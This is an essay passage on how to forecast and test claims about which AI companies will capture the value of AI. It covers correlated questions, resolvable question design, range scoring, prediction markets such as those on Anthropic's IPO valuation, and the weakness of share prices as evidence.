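Questions about AI firms would be worse than questions on unrelated subjects, because the same events affect many answers. A shortage of chips, a recession or a very good free model would change the profits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the same year. Statisticians often approximate the effect with this formula:

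```
equivalent independent questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for questions that always have the same answer. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 questions provide about as much information as three independent ones, and a thousand provide only as much as 3.3.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The accuracy of the prices seemed to vary widely by subject, time horizon and trade size. But many trades were about the same event, and once Le accounted for this, about half of that variation turned out to be noise.

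### Turning a claim into questions

The claim that "leading platforms will capture 20% of AI's value" can't be tested as stated because it doesn't specify which companies, which year, or whether "value" means revenue or profit. The table replaces it with four testable questions.

| Question | Source | Date of answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI and Anthropic together receive at least 20% of what the world spends on AI software and services in 2028? | Company accounts or statements, divided by Gartner's estimate of spending | 30 June 2029 | Costs, and any value customers get beyond what they pay |
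| Will Anthropic's operating profit be at least 20% of its revenue in 2028? | Its annual report to American regulators | 30 June 2029 | The return its investors could have earned elsewhere, and everyone else's gains |
| Will the best open-weight model be more than 180 days behind the best closed one? | Raschka's method, using the Artificial Analysis index | 31 December 2028 | How much customers will pay for the better model |
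| Will the average American user value AI tools at $250 a month or more, twice the 2026 figure? | A survey using the method of Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 30 June 2029 | Gains to businesses and to people in other countries |

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the source used to check it. OpenAI and Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026 is 8.5% of Gartner's figure for spending on AI software and services but half of Exponential View's. By Gartner's figure the companies are far from a 20% share, while by Exponential View's they passed it some time ago. A forecaster who didn't name a source in advance could pick the convenient one afterwards.

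The question also needs to specify which accounting method to use. OpenAI's September run rate was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's, so the outcome of a bet on whether it had passed $60 billion would have depended on the method. The rules should also cover what happens if two of the companies merge or if Gartner stops publishing its estimate.

### What the checkable measures miss

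Someone could answer all of these questions correctly and still be wrong about who keeps the value. For example, a hypothetical AI developer improves on every measure that outsiders can check.

| | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Developer's share of customers' spending | 40% | 50% |
| Developer's economic profit | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| Value created | $300 billion | $600 billion |
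| Developer's share of value created | 5% | 3% |

The firm's revenue, market share and profit all rise, and its share price probably does too. Yet its share of the value created falls from 5% to 3%, because that value grows much faster than its profit. Someone who predicted in 2026 that users would keep a growing part of the gains would have been right, but would have lost a bet that the firm's revenue, market share or profit would fall.

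Profit over several years is the best checkable measure, because a firm can gain revenue and market share by charging too little. It is also the hardest to get. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, but OpenAI is still private and Google doesn't report how much it earns from its models, so outsiders can check only the weaker measures for some of the most important companies.

### Conditional forecasts, yearly questions and ranges

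Forecasters can test their reasons before the final outcome is known by making *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if a stated condition is met. For example, a forecaster might predict that if the best open-weight model stays no more than 180 days behind the best closed one throughout 2028, Anthropic's operating profit that year will be below 10% of revenue. People who think competition will wipe out developers' profits should agree, while those who think customers will stay with their supplier anyway should disagree.

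Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress only a 14% chance, so their growth forecasts for that case will probably never be tested. If each condition has an even chance, two forecasters need about 32 questions to get 16 results. The condition can also have causes that affect the result. For example, poor profits might force closed developers to cut their research, which would help open models stay close. The forecast would then seem to confirm a theory that reverses cause and effect.

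Yearly questions give results sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round of the AI 2025 survey, which again includes revenue. Repeating a question shows whether forecasters correct their mistakes, and a method whose forecasts are far too low two years in a row deserves less trust. But a yearly question gives only ten answers in a decade, all about the same industry. Forecasters who predict next year's revenue well may still be poor at predicting profits in 2036, since Chan and colleagues found that fast sales growth lasts longer than fast profit growth.

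Forecasters can learn more from each answer by giving a range instead of naming a winner. If the range is meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, a standard scoring rule adds its width to four times the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better. The table applies this rule to the Metaculus group's range for the three developers' combined run rate at the end of 2025, which was about $30.5 billion. The other three forecasters in the table are invented.

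| Forecaster | Range, in billions | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus group | $13.8–26.2 | 12.4 | 17.2 | 29.6 |
| Overconfident | $14–18 | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Very cautious | $10–60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Best of the four | $20–35 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The rule penalizes both false precision and ranges too wide to be useful. Ranges also show when two people barely disagree. If one expects AI developers to keep 2–10% of the value and the other expects 5–20%, a result of 7% falls inside both ranges, and their argument may have been mostly about wording. Forecasters can also give a range for a whole layer's profit, which would still make sense if two developers merged. Ranges don't make the share of value observable, so they are best used for quantities such as profits and prices.

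### Prediction markets

Prediction markets avoid two of the problems above because they give a probability for every question and people lose money on bad forecasts. In early November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion and 6.5% to $1.25–1.5 trillion. By the morning of 19 November, when the shares began trading, they gave the lower range a 62% chance.

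Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, attributes the gap to Polymarket's rule of leaving out shares that Anthropic may issue later. This lowers the company's value at the offer price from $1.5 trillion to about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic had also set a lower price than some people expected, which may explain part of the change. At the first day's close, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion by Polymarket's method and $1.75 trillion with those shares included. A trader who had correctly expected the larger figure to be around $1.7 trillion but hadn't checked the rule would have lost the bet.

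The market was also tiny. Traders had exchanged $319,365 on the question by early November, while Anthropic was about to raise $81 billion. Buying both "yes" and "no" on the favourite cost $1.056 and was certain to pay $1, so a trader whose forecast was slightly better than the market's could have lost money by acting on it.

Distant questions attract even less money. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. The expected gain is 10 cents, or 20%, however long the answer takes. Over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, less than a bond paying 4%. Most traders would rather buy the bond, so few of them correct the price.

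Having to tie up money until a contract resolves pushes prices towards 50%. If a contract costs 10 cents but is worth only 5, betting against it ties up 90 cents for an expected gain of 5 cents, which isn't worth doing for ten years. Unlikely outcomes therefore stay overpriced. Le found that on Kalshi this bias grows with the time left until a contract resolves. For contracts more than a month from resolving, the average correction implies that a price of 70 cents means a probability of about 75%, and 10 cents means about 5%. A market on which of 20 firms will profit most from AI in 2036 would consist mostly of unlikely outcomes, so its prices would be badly biased.

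Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open bets to compensate traders for having their money tied up. Maresca tested this in a simulation with language models as traders. When bets took two years to settle, interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Real people may behave differently, and the result may not hold over ten years.

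The law also limits which bets prediction markets can offer. Before SpaceX went public, The Information reported that Polymarket offered bets on the valuations of private companies only to customers outside the United States. Polymarket settled those bets using Nasdaq Private Market's data on private share sales. Kalshi, which serves Americans, let people bet on when OpenAI would announce a public offering, but not on what the company would be worth. A lawyer told The Information that contracts referring directly to securities fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that only national stock exchanges can sell them to ordinary investors. So American prediction markets have the most trouble offering the bets most closely tied to profit.

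### Whether share prices already test the forecasts

Some people would reply that the stock market already does this on a much larger scale. Investors stake billions of dollars on AI companies' future profits, and anyone with a better forecast can make money by correcting the price. Traders can also be very accurate. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a futures contract on its market value stood at $1.739 trillion, according to Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, and the first day's close valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

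But those traders were predicting what other investors would pay the next day, and one day later the company was worth $1.6 trillion. Neither figure shows how much profit Anthropic will make in 2040.

A patient investor could test the prices by checking whether AI shares earn an unusually low return over many years, as they should if they are too expensive now. Share prices are so volatile that this would take a very long time. To be reasonably sure that a low return isn't bad luck, meaning that the shortfall is two standard errors from zero, the investor would need this many years of data:

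```
years needed = (2 × yearly volatility / yearly shortfall in return)²
```

Suppose an AI developer's shares have a volatility of 50% a year and are so overpriced that they return 5 percentage points a year less than they should. An investor would need 400 years of returns to detect that shortfall, or 25 years if it were 20 points a year. With a diversified group of AI shares that had a volatility of 25%, the investor would need 100 years to detect a shortfall of 5 points.

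Prices of private companies are even weaker evidence. An investor who thinks Anthropic is too expensive can borrow its shares and sell them, which pushes the price down. This is much harder to do with OpenAI because its shares don't trade on an exchange, so its price mostly reflects the opinion of the most eager buyers.
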